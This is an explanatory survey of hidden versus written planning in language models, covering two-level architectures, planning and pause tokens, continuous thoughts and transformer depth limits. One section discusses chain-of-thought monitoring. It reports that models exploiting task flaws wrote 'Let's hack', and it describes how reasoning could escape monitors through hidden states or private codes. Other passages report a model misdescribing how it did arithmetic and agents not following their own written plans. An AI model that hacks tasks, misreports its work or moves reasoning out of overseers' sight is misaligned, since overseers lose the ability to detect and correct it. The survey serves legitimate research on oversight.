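# Hidden Plans and Two-Level Architectures in Language Models

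## Hidden plans, written plans and the terms needed to compare them

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Many tasks, such as finishing a rhyme, writing a program or booking a trip, go better if the system already has a plan for what comes several pieces later. The plan can be written in the text, as an outline or a list of steps, or hidden in the numbers the network computes to produce each piece, which readers never see. Some researchers build networks with a separate level for hidden plans. A well-known example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model of 2025, a small puzzle solver with a slow part and a fast part. Others look for hidden plans in ordinary language models, which weren't designed to have them. Both groups use the words "plan" and "hierarchy", but they often mean different things by them.

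### One trip, three forms of plan

Suppose an agent (a language model that can search websites, fill in forms and make payments) has to book a trip to a conference in Lisbon for under 900 euros. Before opening any site, it might write a three-line plan: find a flight that lands by Monday evening, book a room near the venue with the remaining money, and register for the conference last. Each line is a subgoal, an intermediate aim that guides several later steps, and finding the flight alone may take thirty clicks.

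The same agent could use a learned symbol. Suppose its vocabulary contains sixteen extra symbols that have no dictionary meaning and acquired their uses during training. Someone who collected a few hundred cases could work out that symbol 7 tends to come before flight searches, but couldn't learn about Monday evening or the budget from the symbol alone.

The plan could instead be a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The network might carry 512 numbers from click to click, beginning 0.21, −1.37, 0.04. Together they can encode the deadline, the budget and a mild preference for refundable tickets, but no one can see any of this by looking at them.

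These forms are older than language models. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) surveys hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from reward to act at more than one level. It lists an index, a vector and a goal among the usual ways to identify a subtask. An index typically restricts the agent to a small, fixed set of behaviours. Neighbouring vectors can stand for similar behaviours, so the agent can also use vectors in between. A goal has an inherent meaning, though not necessarily one in words.

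The line between open and hidden plans is partly a matter of choice. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls planning explicit if the plan is part of the model's output and implicit if it is part of the network's internal activity. By that rule symbol 7 is explicit, even though someone checking the booking would find it hardly more readable than the vector. The term "hidden plan" (or "latent plan") therefore means any plan that a network holds in its numbers or learned symbols rather than in readable words.

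Text also differs from a vector in that it stays fixed once written. After the agent writes "lands by Monday evening", those words constrain what follows. Chadha (2026) observes in *When to Re-Plan* that nothing forces a similar commitment on a network that works by updating internal numbers. Such a network can revise its aim at every update, or never.

### The machinery in brief

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. The network first turns each token into an embedding, a vector that represents the token. The vector then passes through a stack of transformer layers, each with two main components. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron processes information within each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). The vector a layer outputs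 at a given position is called a hidden state. The network uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of them becomes the next token in the text.

A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly, each time starting from the state produced by the previous pass, so it can keep computing without writing anything. An ordinary language model gets extra computation by writing intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer and reading them back as input.

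Training adjusts the numbers in a network using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the error would change if each number changed slightly. Each number is moved a little in the direction that lowers the error. This procedure does not label the hidden states, so researchers have to find out afterwards what a state represents. One common tool is ablation, which means removing part of the system, or overwriting it with zeros, and measuring how much worse the results get.

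### Three things called hierarchy

A hierarchy over the sequence groups small units into larger ones, such as letters into words or words into sentences. Any stretch of input can form a chunk, which a higher level treats as one unit. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes H-Net, a network of this type. An encoder reads the full sequence, a chunking layer compresses it into fewer vectors, a main network processes the shorter sequence, and a decoder expands the result to the original length. H-Net learns where to put the chunk boundaries instead of cutting the input into fixed-size blocks.

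In a hierarchy over computation, parts of a network update at different rates. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a design in which a low-level module updates several times for each update of a high-level module. Both modules hold a state for the whole puzzle grid, and the high-level module's units are no larger than the low-level module's.

A hierarchy over actions separates subgoals from the steps that reach them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the need with a drone whose controller acts every 0.03 seconds. A 30-second mission then contains 1,000 decisions, and hardly any of them require rethinking where the drone is going. The standard way to formalize such a hierarchy is the option, which Klissarov and colleagues define as a triple ⟨*I*, *π*, *β*⟩. *I* is the set of states in which the option may start, *π* selects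 actions while it runs, and *β* gives the probability of stopping in each state. For "find a flight", *I* might require that the dates are known, *π* would choose the clicks, and *β* would become 1 once the agent holds a seat. A high-level policy then chooses among options rather than individual clicks.

A system can be hierarchical in one of these senses without the others. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model updates at two speeds but works on a single grid. An agent that writes "find a flight" and then clicks through thirty pages can run on a plain transformer, in which every layer runs once per token. A system can also combine the senses. *Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (2026) applies H-Net's chunking to sequences of actions, so that a chunk becomes a skill lasting many steps. A model may also plan without any built-in hierarchy.

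### Four tests for a plan

One of the clearest cases comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an ordinary transformer language model from Anthropic. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model's second line compared his hunger to "a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the researchers found active features (patterns of internal activity that people can match to concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead, and the words leading up to the ending also changed.

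This case meets four conditions that together justify calling a hidden state a plan:

1. The state forms before the steps it concerns.
2. It stays in force over several of those steps.
3. Altering it alters the steps.
4. It carries information about what comes later, beyond a record of the work so far.

Published definitions each cover a part of this list. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), the representation of a future word must cause the model to produce both that word and a lead-in that suits it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that plans writes "an" because "accountant" is coming. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) is stricter about the third condition. Suppressing a candidate feature must change the next token and at least one token between that and the target, and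 it must make the target disappear. The paper also tests the carrot line on a much smaller model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, which rhymed successfully with "a crunchy habit" but failed the test. It seems to have picked the rhyme only on reaching the end of the line, so a good rhyme doesn't prove that a model planned it.

Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating the fourth condition as sufficient. Researchers usually check it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from hidden states. Hanna and Ameisen give the counterexample of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the task needs no planning.

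The same gap appears in real models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families complete couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could identify the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then used patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another run, here a run with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the output followed the rhyme from the other run in up to 63% of samples. In every other model they tested, patching at the line break did almost nothing. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line and made almost no use of the readable information at the line break.

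Information about the outcome may also be too vague to guide any steps. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed hidden states during chains of thought. On easy questions, the early states held a rough hint of the final answer. When the model had to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times, the probe's accuracy stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, and then jumped above 90%. Those early states don't appear to contain a route to the answer.

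The second condition, persistence, takes different forms in different networks. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "rabbit" features are active only at the line break, but the plan can still govern the whole line because attention lets every later position read the state stored there. A recurrent network overwrites its state, so persistence depends on how long an aim survives before it is overwritten. Chadha added a subgoal vector to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and varied how many fast steps it stayed fixed for. When the vector changed at every step, the training loss (a measure of error, so lower is better) was 1.674, worse than the 1.640 of the model with no subgoal. Holding the vector for three steps lowered the loss to 1.544.

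This fits the idea that an aim rewritten at every step does not function as an aim, but the evidence is weak. The losses were measured on training data, and they ranged from 1.540 to 1.662 across five repeat runs of the three-step setting, so at least one run did worse than the model without subgoals.

### Why a slow module or a larger chunk is not yet a plan

Wang and colleagues describe their high-level module as responsible for "slow, abstract planning". The design guarantees some persistence, since this module's state stays fixed while the fast module's state updates. The slow state is also passed to the fast module, so it can influence the steps. But training determines what the slow state contains.

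The slow state might contain a draft of the answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) argues in *Less is More* that this state "is simply the current (embedded) solution", which the network's output stage can turn into a filled-in grid at any moment. In the Lisbon case, the counterpart would be a half-completed booking form. The form lasts, and changing it changes what the agent does next, but it need not contain anything about the order of the remaining steps. A draft resembles the final answer and so is loosely "about" the future, which is why the fourth condition requires more than a record of the work so far.

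Experiments on the trained network don't show a fixed role for the slow state either. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that on Sudoku it carries the developing solution. On mazes, they patched in states from a different maze. Replacing the slow state made little difference until the final step, but replacing the fast state cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from step 4 onwards, so the fast module was carrying the route. It is easy to confuse a solution with a plan, and Rodrigues and Kang use both terms for the slow Sudoku state, calling it a "solution state" in the text and a "dynamic plan" in a figure caption.

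Larger chunks raise a different problem, which is that a chunk normally summarises something already there. In the version of H-Net's rule that *Hierarchical Latent Action Model* uses, the score for starting a new chunk at position *t* is

*p*ₜ = ½ (1 − **q**ₜ₋₁ · **k**ₜ),

where **q** and **k** are vectors that the network computes from neighbouring positions. A boundary falls wherever *p*ₜ reaches 0.5, that is, wherever the two vectors are unrelated or opposed. The rule detects a change between one position and the next. It makes no reference to later positions. Training may still push information about the future into a chunk's vector, but someone has to show that it did. The case is stronger if the network produces the vector for a sentence first and then writes the words from it, because the timing is then right by construction. Whether the words obey the vector remains a matter for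 experiment.

An agent may also fail to follow a written plan. It can write "flight first" and then book the hotel. Models also give inaccurate accounts of their own work. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. Inside the network, one pathway had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Written plans are still legible, meaning that a person can tell from their form what the plan is and compare it with what the agent does. Anyone can delete the line about Monday evening and see whether the agent books a later flight. The same check on a vector requires a probe, a patch and access to the network's internals. This difference directly affects monitorability, which is how well an overseer can predict or detect what a model does.

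## Three views on whether a model should plan in words

Written plans are easier to check than hidden ones, so anyone who prefers hidden plans has to show that planning in text has drawbacks. Some researchers think the drawbacks are serious. Others think models can do useful work outside text but don't need a separate planning level to do it. A third group wants to keep reasoning in text because people can read it.

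### Plans should leave text

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model paper, by Wang and colleagues, calls chain of thought "a crutch, not a satisfactory solution". They object that it relies on "brittle, human-defined decompositions", in which one wrong or misplaced step can derail everything after it. For example, an agent may pay the Lisbon conference fee before finding that no affordable flight arrives in time. They add that chain of thought often needs a lot of training data and produces many tokens, which makes it slow.

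Their main evidence is a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. The chain-of-thought models they tested in 2025 solved none of them, while their small network, trained on 1,000 examples, solved more than half. The comparison is uneven because the small network was trained on this kind of puzzle, while the language models were general-purpose. The result shows that a specialised network can solve hard puzzles without words, but it doesn't show that writing held the language models back.

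Another complaint is about bandwidth, the amount of information that one step can pass to the next. A token chosen from a vocabulary of *V* tokens carries at most log₂ *V* bits, or about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 150,000. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 40,960 bits. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, put the ratio at roughly 2,700 to 1. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), a hidden state can also hold the alternatives the model considered, their relative probabilities and its uncertainty. An agent that writes down only "the 17:40 flight" doesn't record that the morning flight was almost as good.

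*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that this narrow channel matters. In an ordinary transformer, a layer can read what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, but the top layer's result can return to the bottom only as a written token. Wang, Cai and colleagues fed the top hidden state back in alongside the token. Their models with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) matched or approached standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and often wrote shorter reasoning. These gains don't show whether the returned states contain plans.

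A hidden state's capacity is also a poor guide to how much information a model needs to carry. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some of what a hidden state carries may be noise or spurious correlations. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates that an agent on its benchmark had to remember between 110 and 281 bits of information, which would fit in 7 to 17 perfectly packed tokens. Readable text took about 20 tokens per item, which is much less compact but still practical for a short plan. The bandwidth argument therefore seems weaker for plans, which are usually coarse, than for the detailed calculations between the steps of a plan.

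Wang and colleagues also cite neuroscience evidence from *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024). Some people with severe language impairments can still do mathematics, reason about cause and effect and work out what someone else believes. In brain scans, the areas that handle language don't respond to mathematical reasoning. Watumull disputes the paper's interpretation in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, arguing that language creates thoughts and is primarily for communicating with oneself.

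Even if Fedorenko and colleagues are right about people, the analogy with language models is loose, since these models learned much of what they can do from text. Their conclusion also supports planning in words, because a format that is good at conveying thoughts to others is a sensible one for a plan that others have to check.

A stronger point is that much of a model's reasoning already happens outside the text. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites experiments in which hidden states could be used to predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had finished writing its reasoning. Stopping the model early then reduced accuracy little or not at all. But hidden states may predict whether an answer will be correct without containing a plan for reaching it.

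### One network, applied repeatedly, is enough

Jolicoeur-Martineau accepts hidden reasoning but writes that "hierarchy is not needed". In this view, a puzzle solver needs the question, its current answer and some working notes, and a single small network (the Tiny Recursive Model) can update both the notes and the answer.

People who take this view attribute most of the benefit to repetition with feedback. In a training method called deep supervision, the network makes an attempt, receives a loss and starts the next attempt from the state it has just reached. Over many rounds, it learns to improve half-finished answers. The gradient doesn't pass from one round back into the previous one, so training needs less memory.

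Two studies support this explanation. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, found that the repeated rounds mattered much more to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score than its two-speed design did. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) studies a simpler network that carries a single hidden state from round to round. Deep supervision also "seems to be a main driver of performance" in this network, on both Sudoku and ARC-AGI-1, the first version of that benchmark.

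Wang and colleagues reply that ordinary recurrent networks settle too early, so that after a few passes the state barely changes and further passes accomplish nothing. In their design, each update of the slow module gives the fast module a new starting point, which sets it working again. If they are right, two speeds could be useful even when the slow state contains no plan, because the slow updates would keep the computation going.

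The same suspicion applies to language models. A learned symbol placed before a reasoning step may help because it indicates what kind of step comes next, or only because it gives the network one more position at which to compute.

### Plans should stay in text

The best-known argument for planning in words is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. It proposes that an automated monitor read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of intended misbehaviour. The developer could then block the response, substitute a safer action or investigate further.

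The chain of thought may reveal things that the final answer conceals. Training for reasoning often rewards only the result, so the model has little direct incentive to make its intermediate text look good. In tests, models that exploited flaws in their tasks have written phrases such as "Let's hack" there.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be useful. The first is propensity. Models tend to write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it, though this habit could disappear if, for instance, a model learned that someone was watching. The second is necessity. In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but only a written token can carry it from a late layer back to an early one. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text at some point.

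This doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. But Korbak and colleagues expect today's models to use words roughly as people do, because the models learned to use them from human writing.

They call the opportunity fragile because developers could lose it in several ways:

- Heavier training on results alone could let the chain drift away from readable English.
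- Training the chain directly, for example to be shorter or to contain nothing offensive, could make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision.
- Pressure can also arrive indirectly. The same network weights often produce both the chain and the answer, so training answers to look good may change the chain as well.
- New architectures could carry out long reasoning in hidden states and leave nothing for a monitor to read.

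Even without these changes, a chain of thought can look harmless while the incriminating reasoning stays hidden, and some dangerous acts need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend adding monitoring to other safety methods. They don't ask for a ban on hidden reasoning, and they accept that firmly committing to preserve today's chains might rule out useful ways of training models to reason more safely.

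The argument from necessity is weaker for plans, because a plan that takes hundreds of steps to carry out may take only a few to form. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, settled on "rabbit" before writing any of the line that ended with it. The need to write out long reasoning makes it hard to hide, but gives much less protection against a short plan that the model can form in a single pass.

### What the limit on depth shows

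The first and third views both start from the fact that a transformer has a fixed number of layers. When someone repeatedly swaps five cups, each swap acts on the arrangement left by the one before. Complexity theorists widely believe that no fixed number of layers is enough to work out where each cup ends up after arbitrarily many swaps.

The limit is called TC⁰, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size whose gates can check whether most of their inputs are on. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside this class. Wang and colleagues use this limit to motivate their architecture. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that getting around the limit with extra width would probably require the width to grow impossibly fast with the length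 of the input.

But writing also gets around the limit. A model can write down the position of the cups after each swap and read it back before the next. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that *T* written steps raise the number of serial computations a model can do from its fixed depth to *T*. However, the chain has to be long enough. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows with the logarithm of the input length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input length adds much more.

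The theory has some experimental support. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites an early test on school mathematics problems, in which a six-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it was trained to answer without intermediate steps. In the paper's own tests, writing out the steps helped only on problems that are inherently serial.

*To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) cites a proof that a transformer that applies its layers *T* times can simulate *T* steps of chain of thought. When the number of steps is very small, looping can do more than a written chain of the same length. To decide whether two points in a graph are connected, a model needs a number of loops that grows only logarithmically with the graph's size, whereas written chains that short stay within the complexity class TC⁰.

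Jolicoeur-Martineau puts the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's effective depth at 384 layers. By a rough count, a language model with 32 layers passes through the same number by writing 12 tokens, although each token carries only a few bits to the next pass. Wang and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the Universal Transformer, an older design that loops over its layers, can also compute anything a computer can, given enough time and memory. The depth limit is a good reason to give a model more serial steps, but it isn't by itself a reason to hide those steps or divide them into two levels.

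Text and loops differ in memory. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) finds that a loop carrying only a small state runs short of memory rather than depth, whereas a model that reasons in text can still read the tokens it has written.

They also differ in what an overseer can see. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest series of computations a model can perform between one readable point and the next. For a transformer with *L* layers, *T* tokens and hidden states of *D* numbers, this opaque depth grows no faster than

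*L* (log *T* + log *D*).

For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, they calculate an upper bound of 11,662 simple operations in sequence. If the model reasons through *N* hidden steps instead of written ones, the bound is multiplied by *N*, so a hidden chain of 1,000 steps would raise it roughly a thousandfold. They want models with high serial depth but low opaque depth, which means models that reason at length but frequently put their reasoning into readable form.

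The full-bandwidth transformer shows why the two quantities need separate names. Wang, Cai and colleagues say that its feedback increases serial depth by at most a constant factor over what writing tokens already provides. But the model also passes its hidden state from one token to the next alongside the text, so a long computation no longer has to pass through words. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) warn that scaled-up versions could greatly increase opaque depth.

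Sheffield and colleagues also propose a rule for what counts as readable. A token qualifies if its meaning came from training on material people can understand, or if someone gave it a clear meaning. A learned symbol such as the Lisbon agent's symbol 7 fails, even though it appears in the output. They deliberately don't consider whether later reinforcement learning has made the words hard to follow, so a low score doesn't guarantee a legible plan.

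### The questions that divide the views

Five questions separate these positions, and experiments can address all of them.

1. Does a plan level help beyond the extra computation it brings? A fair test compares it with a model that gets the same computation and no plan.
2. Does the split between fast and slow modules matter? The comparison here is with a single network that runs for as many rounds and receives the same feedback.
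3. Do results from puzzles carry over to language and agents? A Sudoku has one correct grid, which training can compare with the network's answer after every round. A conversation or a trip rarely has a single correct result.
4. Can people read hidden plans? If probes and patches could recover them reliably, moving plans out of text would cost overseers much less.
5. What does text cost, and what does it protect? The cost shows up in tokens, time and lost accuracy, and the benefit in misbehaviour that a monitor catches only because the model wrote its reasoning down.

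## Planning tokens, pause tokens and continuous thoughts

An easy way to give a language model a hidden plan is to add a few symbols to its vocabulary and train it to use them. If accuracy then rises, the cause may be the plan or only the extra computation that the symbols allow. Researchers in 2023 and 2024 tried symbols that label the coming step, symbols with no content, and raw hidden states in place of symbols. Later experiments have changed how researchers interpret those results.

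### A label before each step

Wang, Caccia and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens*, trained models to write a learned symbol, called a planning token, before each step of a solution. In one of their examples, a school problem, Chenny is 10, Alyana is 4 years younger than Chenny, Anne is 2 years older than Alyana, and the model has to find Anne's age.

The training data include a worked solution, which the researchers split at its line breaks. This gives one step for Alyana (10 − 4 = 6), one for Anne (6 + 2 = 8) and a line with the answer. They then gave each step a type, and compared three ways of choosing it:

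- Arithmetic types name the operation, so Alyana's step gets "minus" and Anne's gets "plus".
- Cluster types come from hidden states. A language model reads the whole solution, the researchers average its last hidden states over each step, and a standard algorithm sorts the resulting vectors into a few groups of neighbours.
- Learned codes come from a small extra network, which rebuilds each step's vector from a mixture of a few reference vectors. The reference vector with the largest share becomes the type.

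With cluster types, Alyana's step falls into group 1 and Anne's into group 3. The researchers put each group's tokens before its step, so the training text runs: question, group-1 tokens, 10 − 4 = 6, group-3 tokens, 6 + 2 = 8, answer tokens, 8. They then took an already trained model and trained it further on these texts, which is called fine-tuning. The model learned to predict everything after the question, including the planning tokens. At test time it gets only a question and generates planning tokens and steps in turn until it reaches the answer.

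During training, a planning token's type comes from a step that already exists. At test time, the model has to choose the type before it writes the step, so the token comes first, as a plan would. But it can hold only a small part of a plan, because a choice among five types carries at most 2.3 bits and describes a single step.

The new symbols add less than 0.001% to the number of trainable parameters. Wang, Caccia and colleagues tested three models on three sets of mathematics problems, and planning tokens raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 percentage points over plain fine-tuning. The two larger models also improved on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The accuracies on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, were as follows.

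| Tokens before each step | Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) | Llama 2 (7 billion) | Llama 2 (13 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 38.2% | 44.6% |
| The same tokens every time | 15.4% | 38.5% | 47.9% |
| Arithmetic types | 15.0% | 39.5% | 41.9% |
| Cluster types | 14.5% | 39.1% | 49.6% |
| Learned codes | 15.8% | 40.0% | 50.6% |

Tokens that never vary carry no information about what kind of step comes next, so the second row estimates how much extra computation helps. The extra computation accounts for 2.9 of the 3.3 points that learned codes gained on Phi-1.5, 3.3 of 6.0 on the 13-billion-parameter Llama, and only 0.3 of 1.8 on the smaller Llama. Arithmetic types, the only ones with an obvious meaning to a person, made the largest model perform worse than it did without planning tokens.

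The advantage of typed tokens over identical ones also depends on how many the model writes per step. With two tokens per step on the 7-billion-parameter Llama, learned codes scored 40.0% and identical tokens 37.9%. With six, the scores were 38.8% and 38.5%, and with ten, they were 38.2% and 38.3%. (The main comparison lists the 40.0% under six tokens, not two.) GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so even the largest of these gaps is about 28 questions.

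The trained model attends to the types. Learned codes received more attention than ordinary words, while identical tokens received much less. This is weak evidence of planning, because attention weights don't show what the model does with the information. The main experiments also don't test random types, or overwrite the model's chosen type to see whether the next step changes.

Later designs use the symbols to encode plans or replace written reasoning. *iCLP* (2025) converts short written plans into codes from a learned codebook and trains the model to write these codes before its reasoning steps. In *CIRF* (2026), the model replaces full steps with a symbol for each operation and the result of that operation, then gives the answer. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) uses learned symbols as the reasoning trace. These methods can shorten the output, but they make the source of a gain harder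 to identify because the symbols now replace the reasoning as well as introduce it.

### Symbols with no content

In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) studied extra computation on its own. A transformer that has read *K* tokens computes *K* vectors in each layer before it chooses the next token. Goyal and colleagues appended *M* copies of a single learned symbol, the pause token, to the question and ignored the model's output until it had read the last copy. The model therefore computes *K* + *M* vectors in each layer before it answers.

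They also used pauses in pretraining, when a model first learns from general text. This text doesn't mark where an answer begins, so they inserted pauses at random positions, making up 10% of each sequence. The loss skips every position where the next token is a pause, because the pauses are there only to delay the next real word, and predicting where they fall wouldn't help the model learn anything useful.

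The results depended heavily on whether pretraining included the pauses. A one-billion-parameter model with pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning improved on eight of nine tasks. The gain was 18 points on SQuAD, where the model finds an answer in a passage, but only one point on GSM8K, from 7.5% to 8.5%. With pauses in fine-tuning alone, the model improved on about five tasks, usually by less, and got worse on GSM8K. Wang, Caccia and colleagues also found a drop on GSM8K when they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama with pauses after the question. It scored 37.2%, a point below the same model fine-tuned without pauses. Goyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary pretraining teaches a model to answer quickly, and that fine-tuning is too short to undo this.

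Pause tokens let a model do more computation in parallel, but they don't add sequential operations because they all pass through the layers at the same time. Written reasoning does add sequential operations, since each token can depend on the one before it.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a four-layer transformer on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model gets a list of short digit strings and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum. With 12 strings, a model that answered at once reached 66% accuracy, which is close to guessing, while a model that first processed a row of dots reached 100%. The dots provide extra width for dividing up the work, because each one can add a different pair of strings in one layer and look for a third string that cancels the sum in the next.

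The model learned to use the dots only with the help of written reasoning, which replaced the dots in half of its training examples and broke the puzzle into the same independent pairs. When the examples contained only dots, accuracy on 14 strings stayed around 71%, no better than answering at once. When each written step depended on earlier results, as human reasoning usually does, the model failed to use the dots in eight of nine training runs. Pfau and colleagues point out that dots leave a transformer inside the complexity class TC⁰, so they wouldn't help a model follow an arbitrarily long shuffle of five cups.

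Earlier tests of Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found no gain from such filler, but Pfau and colleagues thought that one might appear at larger scale, and later models did show one. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when a meaningless count ("1 2 3 …") came before the answer. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger effects in DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model. Filler raised its accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Filler placed before the question served as a control, because tokens in a transformer can attend only to what precedes them, so the model couldn't use those positions to work on the question.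 This filler didn't help.

However, the type of filler affects accuracy. Brauer and colleagues found that scores on the single-fact questions were about ten points lower with scrambled sequences than with dots or ordered counting. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), lists of animals or colours reduced a large Qwen model's multiplication accuracy to almost zero, whereas Fibonacci numbers improved it by 1.5%. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice tests, mostly in smaller models, and large losses with some kinds of token. A control with meaningless tokens can therefore do badly because the tokens distract the model rather than because they lack a plan.

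The hidden state at a token without content can also hold a lot of information. Brauer and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 on pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They then copied the internal states at the filler dots from the first question's run into the second's. In the second run's ranking of possible answers, the answer to the first question rose from roughly 96th to 11th place, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The states at the dots therefore held information that influenced the answer. This information consisted of retrieved facts and partial results, arranged much as they would be in a single pass through the layers. This looks like ordinary calculation spread over more tokens, and none of it amounts to choosing how to solve the problem.

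### Feeding the hidden state back

Continuous thoughts provide depth as well as width. Between one step and the next, a language model normally has to pick a word and read it back. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, left out the word. In their method, called Coconut, the last hidden state itself becomes the next input. If the question ends at position *i*, the network at a later position *t* reads

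e(*x*₁), …, e(*x*ᵢ), *h*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₊₁, …, *h*ₜ₋₁,

where e(*x*) is the embedding of a token and each *h* is a hidden state from the position before. Hao and colleagues call these states continuous thoughts. After a fixed number of them, the model returns to words.

Models don't learn this from questions and answers alone, so a training curriculum removes the written steps one at a time. In the ages problem, the model first learns to write both steps. Next, two continuous thoughts replace 10 − 4 = 6, and the model writes only 6 + 2 = 8 and the answer. Then two more thoughts replace 6 + 2 = 8, and the model writes only the answer. At each stage, the loss covers only the remaining words. The loss doesn't require a thought to encode the step it replaced, but a thought that encodes the number 6 makes the next line easier to predict.

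Hao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and trained several versions with parts missing. Besides GSM8K, they used ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles built from invented facts such as "every wug is a blicket". The model has to find a chain of these facts that links a name to one of two categories.

| Version | Steps removed gradually | Extra positions | State fed back | GSM8K | ProsQA |
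|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | no | no | no | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Pause tokens | no | yes | no | 16.4% | 75.9% |
| Curriculum only | yes | no | no | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Curriculum with pause tokens | yes | yes | no | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut without curriculum | no | yes | yes | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Coconut | yes | yes | yes | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Written chain of thought | no | written steps | no | 42.9% | 77.5% |

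On ProsQA, nearly all of the improvement comes from the curriculum rather than the thoughts. On GSM8K, the curriculum adds 5.1 points, the extra positions another 2.5 and the feedback another 10. But the last comparison changes two things at once, because feeding a state back lets it carry content from one position to the next and also makes the network run several more times in sequence. Pause tokens run in parallel, so a version with as many pauses as thoughts has the same number of tokens but much less depth.

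Coconut's reasoning is hidden, but its architecture doesn't have two levels. Zhu and colleagues note that it reuses the same transformer layers without adding any. Every thought passes through the same weights at the same rate, and no part of the network sets a goal for another to carry out. One thought may hold a subgoal and the next a calculation, but the design doesn't distinguish between them. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) comes closer to a two-level design because it separates the planner from the decoder.

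### What later tests found

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) repeated the main comparison on GPT-2 and found a similar gap on GSM8K, with 35.7% for Coconut and 26.4% for the pause-token version. Removing the thoughts at test time barely changed Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA, from 98.0% to 97.8%, but reduced it to 7.7% on GSM8K.

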